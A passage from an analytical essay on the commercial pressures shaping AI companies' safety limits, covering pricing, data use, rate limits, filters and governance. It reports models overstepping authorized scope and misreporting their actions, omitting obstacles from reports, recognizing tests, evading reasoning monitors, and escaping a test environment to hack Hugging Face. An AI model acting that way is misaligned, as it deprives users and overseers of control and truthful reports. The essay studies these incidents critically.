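The loss from a single refusal can be smaller than this, because the customer presumably still pays for the model to read the contract and write the refusal. A refusal of 50 tokens would bring in about 1.5 cents. If a filter rejects the request with an error, the provider might earn nothing, since according to Google's *Billing*, a guide for developers, the company doesn't charge for requests that fail in this way. The larger loss comes from the requests that would have followed. If the refusal stops a program that would have sent a hundred more contracts, the provider loses $1.25.

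Under a flat fee, extra requests add costs but no revenue. A $20 monthly subscription covers the computing for 2,000 of these requests. A user who makes 300 costs the company $3 and leaves it $17, while one who makes 5,000 costs it $50, a loss of $30. But if a refusal makes the light user one percentage point more likely to cancel, the company loses an expected 17 cents a month, about 14 times the margin on a request sold by the token. A subscription business can therefore limit volume strictly and still have a strong reason to avoid refusals.

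Real subscriptions allow very heavy use. FinOps LLM's *How much Codex does ChatGPT Pro include?* (2026) measured 27 weekly allowances on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A full week's allowance on the $20 ChatGPT Plus plan was worth a median of $67 at API prices, or about $290 a month. API prices include a profit, but even if the computing cost only a tenth as much, a customer who used the whole allowance every week would cost OpenAI $29 a month. FinOps LLM advertises a free audit beside these results, so it may benefit from striking numbers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that one user had consumed "tens of thousands" in model usage on a $200 plan.

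Advertising instead makes many short conversations much more profitable than long contracts. With the same prices and cost ratio, a 200-token question with a 300-token answer costs about 0.06 cents to compute, so 0.8 cents of advertising revenue leaves a gain of 0.74 cents. This gives a chatbot company some of the same reasons to prolong a visit that social media companies have.

OpenAI has gone furthest in this direction of the three big developers. Intelligibberish's *AI Privacy Audit February 2026* (2026) reports that users of ChatGPT's free tier and low-priced Go plan now see ads based on their ChatGPT activity, while more expensive plans have no ads. The Keyword adds that advertisers send OpenAI purchase data so it can measure whether the ads work, and that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company does not share conversations with advertisers. Google says it does not use Gemini app chats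 to show ads and will tell users if this changes. In *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, effective July 2026, Anthropic repeated its promise to keep Claude free of ads.

### Who trains on what

The companies' own terms show where the learning motive can operate.

| Company | Consumer chats | Business accounts | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains unless the user opts out | No training by default | No training by default; customers can opt in |
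| Anthropic | Trains if the user's training setting is on | No training by default | No training by default; customers can share coding sessions |
| Google | Trains while the "Keep activity" setting is on | Different terms may apply | Trains on the free tier, not on the paid tier |

Data sharing is on by default for paying Plus and Pro subscribers as well as for free users, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Model improvement therefore gives OpenAI a reason to want longer conversations across nearly all of its consumer business. It has the most to gain from them on the cheapest tiers, where advertising gives it a second reason.

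Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when Keep activity is off, Google does not train its models on a person's future chats unless that person submits feedback. A single piece of feedback can include the last 24 hours of chats. Even with the setting off, Google can still turn chats into anonymized data to improve its services. Human reviewers rate some chats as poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better answers, so chats from even a small share of users can produce detailed corrections.

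Anthropic's position changed the most. Until 2025, it differed from its competitors in not training on consumer chats, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*. That year, it asked existing users whether it could train on their chats, and they had to answer by October 8 to keep using Claude. If they agree, Anthropic keeps their data for five years instead of 30 days. The new terms also cover Claude Code sessions on consumer accounts, which are probably more useful than ordinary chats for teaching a model to program.

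The change gave Anthropic a new reason to want more consumer use, because it could now learn from that use in ways it mostly couldn't before. The change does not seem to have loosened every limit, since the filters on Fable 5 blocked many legitimate questions a year later. But nobody outside the company can tell how strict those filters would have been under the old terms.

Google makes the sharpest distinction between free and paid API use. Developers can use Gemini 3.8 Flash for free, and Google uses their content to improve its products. Developers who link a billing account and prepay at least $5 move to the paid tier, where Google doesn't use their content this way. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also apply the paid-tier privacy terms to these accounts in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out models, even when they use the site for free. Blocking a request on the free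 tier therefore saves Google some computing but loses it a possible training example, while blocking the same request on the paid tier loses it a sale but no training data.

Google gives up a developer's data for such a small payment, which suggests that it doesn't value the average developer's data very highly. But it might instead be protecting sales that are worth far more than the data, since few businesses would send customer records or unreleased code to a company that trained on them.

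### Tokens for data

OpenAI offers some developers free use of its models in return for training data, on terms described in its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. An eligible organization whose owner agrees to share its traffic gets up to 1 million free tokens a day on a group of larger models and up to 10 million on a group of smaller ones. Newer and smaller accounts get a quarter of those allowances. OpenAI also processes up to seven shared evaluations a week for free, and discounts the use of models that customers have adapted through reinforcement learning if they share the training data.

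These offers give a rough idea of the learning value. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's prices, 10 million tokens a day would cost $10.50 if nine-tenths of them were input, or about $3,800 over a year. OpenAI's smaller models are priced differently, and it gives up less revenue than this because many developers would not have bought so many tokens. It still has to pay for the computing, so it either expects the data to be worth that much or hopes that developers who build on free tokens will become paying customers.

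Anthropic has a narrower scheme. According to *About the Development Partner Program*, organizations can let Anthropic train on their Claude Code sessions, but Anthropic offers no payment through the program. It stores the sessions for up to two years. Both companies exclude customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the provider does not keep their requests and answers.

For most business traffic, then, v is small, and the pressure to loosen limits comes mainly from m. A provider might find that pressure easier to resist when a customer has only a few odd requests, but a large account brings in the same revenue whether or not the provider learns from it. Charging by the token instead of by subscription may also weaken a provider's reason to invest in safety, as Tsoy's model implies.

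### The record of rate limits

AI companies changed the rate limits on their coding tools many times in 2025 and 2026. The main changes on Claude, ChatGPT and Codex were:

| Date | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Anthropic adds weekly limits to Claude's five-hour ones | Capacity, cost, account sharing and resale |
| May 2026 | Anthropic raises Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% for a time | A promotion |
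| July 2026 | OpenAI drops the five-hour limit on Codex and ChatGPT Work | To let users explore a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| August 2026 | OpenAI restores it for Plus subscribers | Capacity |
| September 2026 | Anthropic ends the promotion but keeps half of the increase | None, beyond promising other improvements |
| November 2026 | OpenAI corrects how it counts some Codex requests | It had been counting them too cheaply |

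None of these reasons is safety, though the first case comes closest because Anthropic was partly complaining about people breaking its rules. In an email to subscribers, reproduced in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, it blamed account sharing, the resale of access, and people who ran Claude around the clock for using up capacity. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of users. Before the announcement, many $200 subscribers had been blocked after a few requests with no explanation, according to Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps*.

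The same article reports that subscribers on the expensive plans could buy more usage at API rates once they reached the limit. Such an offer helps distinguish a cost limit from a safety limit, because a company worried about what someone might do with a model would not sell that person more of it at the ordinary price. In the contract example, a heavy user who moved from the flat fee to token pricing would go from losing the company 1 cent per request to earning it 1.25 cents.

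Many developers still objected. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reports complaints that the company was punishing many users for what a few had done. In our terms, those few were the users the company served at a loss under a flat fee.

### When rivals were more generous

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both giving subscribers more usage. Anthropic raised weekly limits by 50% on May 13, and its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) records an extension to the end of August. OpenAI dropped its five-hour limit in July and kept resetting users' weekly allowances, including when Codex and ChatGPT Work, a related product, together reached 8 million active users and again at 9 million. The tracking site Codex Resets had counted 35 resets by then, about one every nine days on average.

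Neither company kept this up. On August 25, OpenAI restored the five-hour limit for Plus but not Pro subscribers. *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of Codex, presented the limit as a way to manage computing resources while keeping the weekly allowance generous. According to *Codex恢复5小时限额，用户哀嚎* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, some users didn't accept this explanation because Sottiaux had recently said that OpenAI was not short of computing power.

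Four days later Anthropic announced that it would permanently raise Claude Code's standard weekly limits by 25% from September 14. In the same thread, which Reece (2026) reproduced, it said this was a 17% cut from the current level. Taking the old standard as 100, the promotion had raised the limits to 150, and the new standard is 125. The promotion had gone through four end dates in four months. The blogger paddo (2026) argues in *The Raise That Is a Cut* that a promotion lasting that long is in effect the product, but also that people were mistaken to think of 150 as the baseline.

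Google seems to have retreated too. It had advertised "no weekly rate limit" on the top plan for its Antigravity coding tool, but users in *Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*, a thread on its developer forum, say it changed this to "highest weekly rate limits". This is based only on customers' reports.

The timing suggests that competition can raise rate limits quickly, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said it was responding to the other. Hardware limits how far competition can raise them, because a company that offers more computing than it has will soon have a slow or unreliable product. No similar constraint stops a company from relaxing its refusals, since answering a dangerous question takes no more computing than answering a harmless one. The retreats of August 2026 are therefore poor evidence that companies would also step back from a race to loosen safety limits.

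In a less visible change in November, OpenAI emailed customers to say it had been undercounting usage from some requests to its GPT-6.2 models, so they would reach their limits sooner at the same price. Gupta (2026) points out in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that the email gave no figures. If customers can't work out how much their allowance has shrunk, outsiders will have even more trouble checking a rate limit that a company says it set for safety.

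A usage cap that a company sets to save money can still prevent some harm. It limits someone who uses a subscription to write thousands of scam messages or test thousands of websites for weaknesses, but not someone who wants one dangerous answer. The protection is accidental, and it shrinks whenever the company gets enough chips to raise the cap.

### Filters and their running cost

Safety checks also use computing power. A filter built on a language model has to read 22,000 tokens to screen the contract and its summary. Google charges $0.25 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. At that price, the screening would cost 0.55 cents, nearly half of the 1.25-cent margin. A provider running its own filter would pay less than the list price, but it would pay to screen every request, and almost all requests are harmless.

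If the filter also wrongly blocked 1% of requests, the provider would lose an average of only about 0.01 cents of margin per request, or more if blocked users switched to another provider. For long documents, a provider could therefore save more by checking less than by making the filter more precise.

A provider can reduce the cost of filtering by checking requests in two stages. Suppose a very simple check costs 0.05 cents per request and sends the most suspicious 5% to the full filter. The average cost falls to about 0.08 cents. This works only if the first check catches most of the dangerous requests, since the full filter doesn't check the rest.

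The cost of screening also varies with the product. At the same price, screening a 500-token question and answer would cost about 0.01 cents, which is small next to 0.8 cents from advertising. Filters cost more for coding agents, which reread long files many times. A provider that charges a flat fee can't bill for the extra computing, so it has another reason to cap heavy use and to look for a cheaper filter.

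### Privacy terms and missing logs

Some misuse becomes visible only over many requests. A person planning to break into a company's network might ask for a harmless-looking script on Monday, advice on the company's login page on Wednesday and help with an error message the following week. A filter that reads each request separately may pass all three, while an investigator with the logs could see that they are part of the same plan.

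OpenAI normally keeps API traffic for about 30 days to monitor abuse, but eligible enterprise customers can get zero data retention, according to BAA Atlas' *Does ChatGPT train on your data?*. With those customers, OpenAI can block a request as it arrives but can't review it later. It can partly compensate by choosing these customers carefully, since they have to arrange the agreement through its sales staff. This works well for a hospital but less well for a software company with thousands of customers of its own, because OpenAI doesn't know who they are.

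Consumer privacy choices can have a similar effect. When users decline training, Anthropic keeps their chats for 30 days instead of five years. When a Gemini user turns off Keep activity, Google keeps new chats with the account for 72 hours, although reviewers can still examine chats to protect users and the public. In the break-in example, Monday's script would normally have disappeared from the account before the error message arrived.

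Here, learning from users and catching misuse both benefit from longer logs. But that doesn't justify keeping everything, because a five-year record of people's medical questions and quarrels is dangerous if it leaks, and most of those people have done nothing wrong. A provider could keep only what its filters flag, but it would then miss an attacker whose requests each looked harmless.

### Open models and resold accounts

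Someone who runs into a limit can also avoid it by using an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download. Alibaba's Qwen models are a popular example, and Willison has run a recent one with 27 billion parameters on a laptop. No provider can suspend someone who runs a model on their own laptop, and that person can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

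Ordinary customers may switch because of price. 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI restored its five-hour limit, developers outside the United States complained that the $20 plan was now poor value compared with plans for Qwen and similar models. In the strictness model, cheap alternatives make customers quicker to leave over a refusal (a higher a), but they also hold prices down, so each lost request is worth less (a lower m). Looseness depends on the product of a and m, so open models don't necessarily push a provider toward looser limits.

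People can buy access to a company's model from someone other than the company. PCMag's *Anthropic: We're Glad You Like Claude Code, But Stop Reselling Access* reports that some Claude subscribers sold the use of their logins to help pay for expensive plans. In China, people sell throwaway Codex accounts that buyers use for a day. After OpenAI dropped its five-hour limit, one user joked that these accounts had become five times as valuable. 凤凰网 suggests that this trade may have been another reason to bring the limit back.

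Resale weakens safety limits because the provider no longer knows who is using the model, and a buyer whose account is suspended can get another. A flat-fee provider also has a financial reason to stop resale, since five people sharing a $200 plan will use far more of the allowance than one. Anthropic's treatment of its heaviest users may reflect this. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic dropped the five-hour cap for verified accounts on its $200 plan but kept it for some newer accounts. Under token pricing, a reseller is a large customer who pays for every request, so the provider has less reason to object.

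Much misuse takes repeated attempts, and one company's limit can make such misuse more expensive even if dangerous help is available elsewhere. The limit is often pointless, though, when someone needs only a single fact that any open model will supply.

Suppose a successful fraud brings in $100 and each attempt costs the fraudster $5 in time and equipment. With the best model, one attempt in ten succeeds, so each attempt brings in $10 on average, a profit of $5. If limits force the fraudster to use a weaker open model and only one attempt in 25 succeeds, each attempt brings in $4 on average and loses $1, so the fraudster gives up. Another fraudster, whose attempts cost only $2, carries on but earns $2 per attempt instead of $8.

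The same calculation applies to resold access. A $10 throwaway account that lasts for 100 attempts adds only 10 cents to the cost of each. If the provider closes the account after two attempts, the added cost is $5 per attempt, which eliminates the first fraudster's profit. A written ban on resale therefore does little unless the provider finds and closes such accounts quickly.

The reply becomes weaker as open models improve. If the free model succeeds as often as the best one, the provider's limit no longer protects anyone from this fraud, though by then the limit may have given banks months to prepare. A limit is also more effective when several companies keep it, because the fraudster then has worse alternatives. A provider that drops its limit can make everyone else's less effective, even if its market share is small.

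## What has kept limits in place inside companies?

Companies have mostly kept costly limits when the harm would have reached their own customers, or when lawsuits and regulators had already made that harm expensive for the company. Internal rules also seem to have helped keep limits in place at OpenAI in September 2026, when a model did badly on tests of its behavior. Anthropic's refusal to drop two restrictions for the Pentagon is harder to explain by self-interest, because the company lost a large customer almost immediately.

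### The model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but held off over safety concerns. People expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at carrying out tasks without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported the decision on September 28, the day before the company's annual developer conference.

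Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorized, and the other tested whether it reported its actions accurately. If a programmer asked an agent with both faults to repair one function, it might also change the settings of a shared database, then report only the repair.

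Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*). An agent that asks permission at every step is nearly useless for long tasks, so OpenAI couldn't resolve this trade-off by making the model as cautious as possible.

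The decision probably cost OpenAI less than it seemed to at the time. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade than under the original plan, and they could keep paying for GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity in September, so it might not have been able to serve many of the new customers a better model would have attracted.

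OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. An agent that exceeds its instructions and hides what it did harms a paying customer, who can leave. In the strictness model, this means k, the effect of harm on use, is large. Another public failure would have been embarrassing, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that some of its models had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

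The case is good evidence that a company will cancel an imminent launch over a model's behavior, but weaker evidence about limits that protect strangers. Kate Devlin of King's College London, whom Sunil quotes, objected that technology companies, rather than regulators, still decide what is safe.

### Children and sexual content

In October 2025, Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce that limit gradually. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories.

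Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said minors made up less than 10% of users. That is still a substantial share to turn away from the main product, especially since some of them would have become paying adults. But families had sued the company over harm to teenagers, including a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide, and US senators had just proposed banning AI companions for minors. The company cited questions from regulators as one reason for its decision. In the strictness model, this means that the share of the harm the company bears (λ) had risen sharply.

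Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18, whereas OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT from age 13. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors, and that it was developing software to detect subtler signs of age than a user's own statement.

The rule has held partly because Anthropic loses relatively little by keeping it. The company gets most of its revenue from businesses, and since 2024 it has let other companies build products for minors on its API if they add safeguards. A 16-year-old who isn't allowed to use Anthropic's own app may therefore still use Claude through a tutoring service. Anthropic gives up the teenager's subscription and chats but still earns revenue from the tutoring company.

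OpenAI's reasons for delaying its "adult mode" are more ambiguous. Altman had promised that verified adults could have erotic conversations with ChatGPT starting in December 2025. OpenAI first moved the date to the first quarter of 2026 because it needed more time to improve the software that estimates users' ages, which is a safety reason. In March it postponed the feature again, saying that it was giving priority to work that mattered to more users, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and improving its personality.

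The old restriction therefore stayed in place partly because OpenAI was busy. A limit that survives for this reason could be dropped when the company's priorities change. The age check also helped keep the restriction in place, because OpenAI had publicly made the feature depend on it. A manager who wanted to launch early would have had to explain why the condition no longer applied.

### Two restrictions the Pentagon wanted removed

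Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon put far more pressure on a limit. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Anthropic had a defense contract worth up to $200 million, but it let the government's deadline pass in February 2026 without giving in.

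The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This threatened much more than one contract, because other businesses that sell to the military might also have to avoid Claude. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

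The refusal also brought the company some customers. TechCrunch reported that the Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart within days. But Anthropic had little reason to expect this, and new subscribers paying $20 a month do little to replace the trust of large contractors.

These restrictions may have been easier to keep because there were only two, anyone could understand them, and Anthropic's leaders had defended them in public under their own names. People would also have noticed if Anthropic had agreed to mass surveillance after publicly refusing it, whereas a company can lower a filter's threshold by a few points without outsiders knowing. Employees who joined because of the company's views on safety might also have left if it had dropped the restrictions, though that is harder to verify.

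### How an internal rule can stop a launch

A limit is most at risk when users like a product team's version but someone outside the team thinks it is unsafe. A rule for this situation has to settle who reviews the version, what counts as failure and who makes the final decision.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews models that might cause severe harm. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for growth, may accept or reject these recommendations under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with its concerns.

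A minimum safety score keeps good growth figures from making up for a bad safety result. Suppose a company scores each version from 0 to 100 on use and on safety, then averages the two. A version that scores 90 for use and 40 for safety averages 65, and beats one that scores 50 for use and 75 for safety, which averages 62.5. If the company instead requires a safety score of at least 60, it rejects the first version no matter how popular it is. OpenAI's decision in April 2025 resembled averaging, since users' approval outweighed testers' unease.

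A minimum score has weaknesses of its own. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes an unsafe version 5% of the time. If engineers submit 20 unsafe versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

This can happen without anyone cheating, because engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes the test. A company can reduce the problem by keeping some tests secret from the team that trains the model and by using new ones for the final check.

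A minimum set relative to the previous model can also loosen with each release, which a fixed standard avoids. If each release may hide its mistakes 5% more often than the one before, the tenth could do so 63% more often than the original even though every release passed.

Separate reporting lines address a different weakness, people's reluctance to fail a project their own manager needs. They are a version of the division of tasks that Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest. A safety tester who reports to the head of ChatGPT depends for promotion on someone whose success is measured in daily users. If the tester reports to a board committee instead, the head of ChatGPT can dispute the result but can't affect the tester's pay. This separation does little good if the committee hears about problems only from the product team.

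Finally, a company can require written reasons before anyone loosens a limit. A useful record would include the limit, the person who approved the change, the evidence that the risk had fallen, and the result that would reverse the decision. This would make the gradual loosening of limits much easier to detect, though it wouldn't prevent a bad decision. It would also help a company loosen limits that stop too many harmless requests, because staff could cite data instead of instinct.

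### Did OpenAI keep its promise about behavior?

After withdrawing the sycophantic update in 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination (making things up) and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests of deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. It also promised to block launches when indirect measurements or people's judgment gave reason to, even if the A/B test results were good.

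OpenAI has clearly built more tests since then. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, covers whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users about its coding, and is honest when its search tool is broken. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks later is the best evidence that such results can stop a launch. The tests that could block a release in early 2025 dealt mostly with misuse, so they might have missed both of the faults Jain described, neither of which required a malicious user.

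The decision doesn't test the hardest part of the promise. In April 2025 OpenAI had only a few testers' unease to go on, whereas in September 2026 it had two evaluations on which the model had become worse. It isn't known whether the company would now cancel a popular model because a few experienced testers disliked it. It also isn't public whether anyone in the leadership wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra. If no one did, the decision didn't test the safety team's power to block a launch.

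OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite finding problems in its own tests, which makes the record on internal limits less clear. According to OpenAI's summary of those tests, reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most of them, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading software that monitors its reasoning.

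This looks like one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Someone who asks an agent to check 50 invoices needs to know if it couldn't open six of them. But OpenAI had promised only to consider such regressions as grounds for blocking a launch. The omissions may have been small or rare, and a model that stays within scope is less dangerous than one that oversteps and hides it. OpenAI hasn't published a standard for how much deception is too much, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard its predecessor failed or whether OpenAI lowered it.

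Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely and often criticizes OpenAI, considers even the unchanged scores bad news. He expects the tasks to become more demanding and tests to become more misleading as models improve, so the same score would mean the company was losing ground.

At least one problem found in testing led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risks, received early access on October 26 and found that a version without the model's outer filters rarely refused requests for help evading screening. It reported preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request in the test, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

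The versions with full protections had refused throughout, so the repair restored a second barrier while the first was already working. It took at most a week, which suggests that restoring lost refusals needn't delay a launch much. But a quick repair may improve results on the reported test more than it reduces the underlying danger, and a score on the same test can't rule that out.

### What the safety frameworks cover

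OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for the most serious risks. The details differ, but each company names dangerous abilities, tests its models for them and promises stronger protections once a model reaches a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic used its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical blog article.

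These frameworks protect few of the limits that reduce everyday use. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm from a chatbot that flatters someone into leaving his wife, or a companion app that persuades a teenager to stay up until 3 a.m., falls far below that threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI also removed persuasion from its framework, to address it through usage rules and misuse investigations instead. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this change replaced mandatory tests for election disinformation with voluntary ones.

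Even for severe risks, the wording is open to interpretation. OpenAI requires protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the framework, argues that without a stated level of assurance this "isn't much of a commitment". From the same test results, one engineer could estimate the remaining risk at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, and both could say the company had sufficiently minimized it.

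OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026. The framework has a second, higher threshold called Critical. If a model reaches it, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified protections that meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI had not written that standard. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking.

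OpenAI paused two weeks of the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was also rewriting its safety framework. On September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement, it released GPT-6 Astra and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking.

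The framework therefore had real effects under pressure, since a company racing its competitors doesn't leave its largest training run idle without good reason. But the rule was to stop until an adequate standard existed, and OpenAI wrote that standard, judged that it had met the standard and released the model within a month. These events are consistent with either fast, competent work by a large team or a standard written to fit the planned release date.

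### Clauses that let companies loosen their rules

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions. The company must:

- confirm that the risks have actually changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- conclude that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
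- keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

There is a reasonable case for such a clause. Once a competitor's model helps any attacker who asks, OpenAI's refusals mostly inconvenience legitimate security researchers. Strict companies would also lose customers to careless ones, and would then have less money to improve their protections.

The clause still ties OpenAI's limits to the behavior of its least careful serious rival. Suppose protections run from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a competitor releases a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet the fourth condition. The third condition is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met, and a series of small reductions could easily satisfy it. If three companies each raise the overall risk by a tenth, and each considers that too little to matter, the total rises by about a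 third. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, was among the critics Fortune quoted when the clause appeared.

The public acknowledgment is probably the most useful condition, because outsiders can check it. Customers, journalists and regulators would learn that OpenAI was lowering a limit for competitive reasons, and they could object. OpenAI does not appear to have made such an announcement, so the clause has probably not been used yet.

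Google DeepMind's February 2025 version has a similar escape clause. The company wrote that adopting its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because one company's precautions achieve much less if the rest of the industry doesn't take them. Google stated fewer conditions than OpenAI, so its clause is easier to invoke and harder for outsiders to challenge.

Anthropic has gone further and loosened a promise. Its 2023 policy committed it to pausing if its protections fell behind its models' abilities, but TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this commitment in the policy's third version. Anthropic now says it would consider a delay mainly if it were leading the AI race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. In return, it promised more transparency, including regular reports on its models' risks.

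Jared Kaplan argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. If a careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful ones determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Critics can reply that the same argument applied in 2023, when Anthropic knew it had rivals and made the promise anyway. If a company withdraws a commitment once it becomes hard to keep, the commitment limited the company only while keeping it was easy.

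Anthropic's leaders published the new policy in the same week that they refused the Pentagon's demands. They gave up a general promise to pause but kept two specific restrictions despite a threat from the US government. The restrictions did not depend on what competitors did, and keeping them meant losing certain customers, while a pause would have threatened Anthropic's place among the leading developers. This is only one case, but it suggests that companies can bear a large loss of revenue more easily than the prospect of falling behind.

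Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed that developers slow down together, with independent monitoring and regulation. Sunil reports that Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and others dismissed the need for it. Common rules would remove the excuse in these clauses, because no company would have to keep a limit that its rivals had dropped.

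### Who controls Anthropic?

Managers can't write rules that bind the people who choose them. Anthropic tried to address this through an ownership structure in which its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, so a rise in the share price doesn't make them richer. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) describes the arrangement, based on the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public.

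The seven founders also have unusual power, according to the filing. A company they jointly own holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except those board seats. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

Suppose Anthropic keeps a filter that costs it 5% of its revenue, and investors who own most of the company want the filter removed. They could replace the board at an ordinary company, but at Anthropic the trust would still choose most of the directors, and the founders would win most other votes. The investors could still complain or sell their shares, but managers who want to keep a costly limit have considerable protection from them.

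This arrangement protects the limit much less if the managers themselves want to remove it. The founders, who run the company, would still have personal wealth in it after giving most of that wealth away, and they compete with OpenAI and Google for staff, customers and chips whatever the voting rules are. If they wanted to remove the limit, keeping it would depend on directors chosen by the trust being willing to overrule or dismiss them. Those directors are not publicly known to have done either. The trust also didn't prevent the change to the pause commitment, though the trustees may have agreed with it.

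The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. Its durability therefore depends on who would have to agree to an amendment, and whether they would have most reason to seek one just when the trust was about to do something expensive. The trust is still untested. Public shareholders will be a new source of pressure, and the company had none when it filed.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Many of these arrangements depend on employees raising problems. Eleven days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

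OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

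Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might share something the rules prohibited while trying to make an evaluation more accurate, and a company has good reasons to protect customer data and security details. An outsider would need to see what the three sent, what the policy allowed, and how OpenAI had treated people who broke the same rule for reasons unrelated to safety. None of this is public, so the dismissals don't establish that OpenAI punishes dissent.

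They may still make dissent rarer. A tester with a vague worry about a popular model now has to weigh the chance of being right against the risk of losing a well-paid job, and that risk may seem larger after three colleagues have gone. OpenAI's promise to act on people's judgment even when the numbers look good is most useful in that situation, but the company can't act on a worry that nobody reports.

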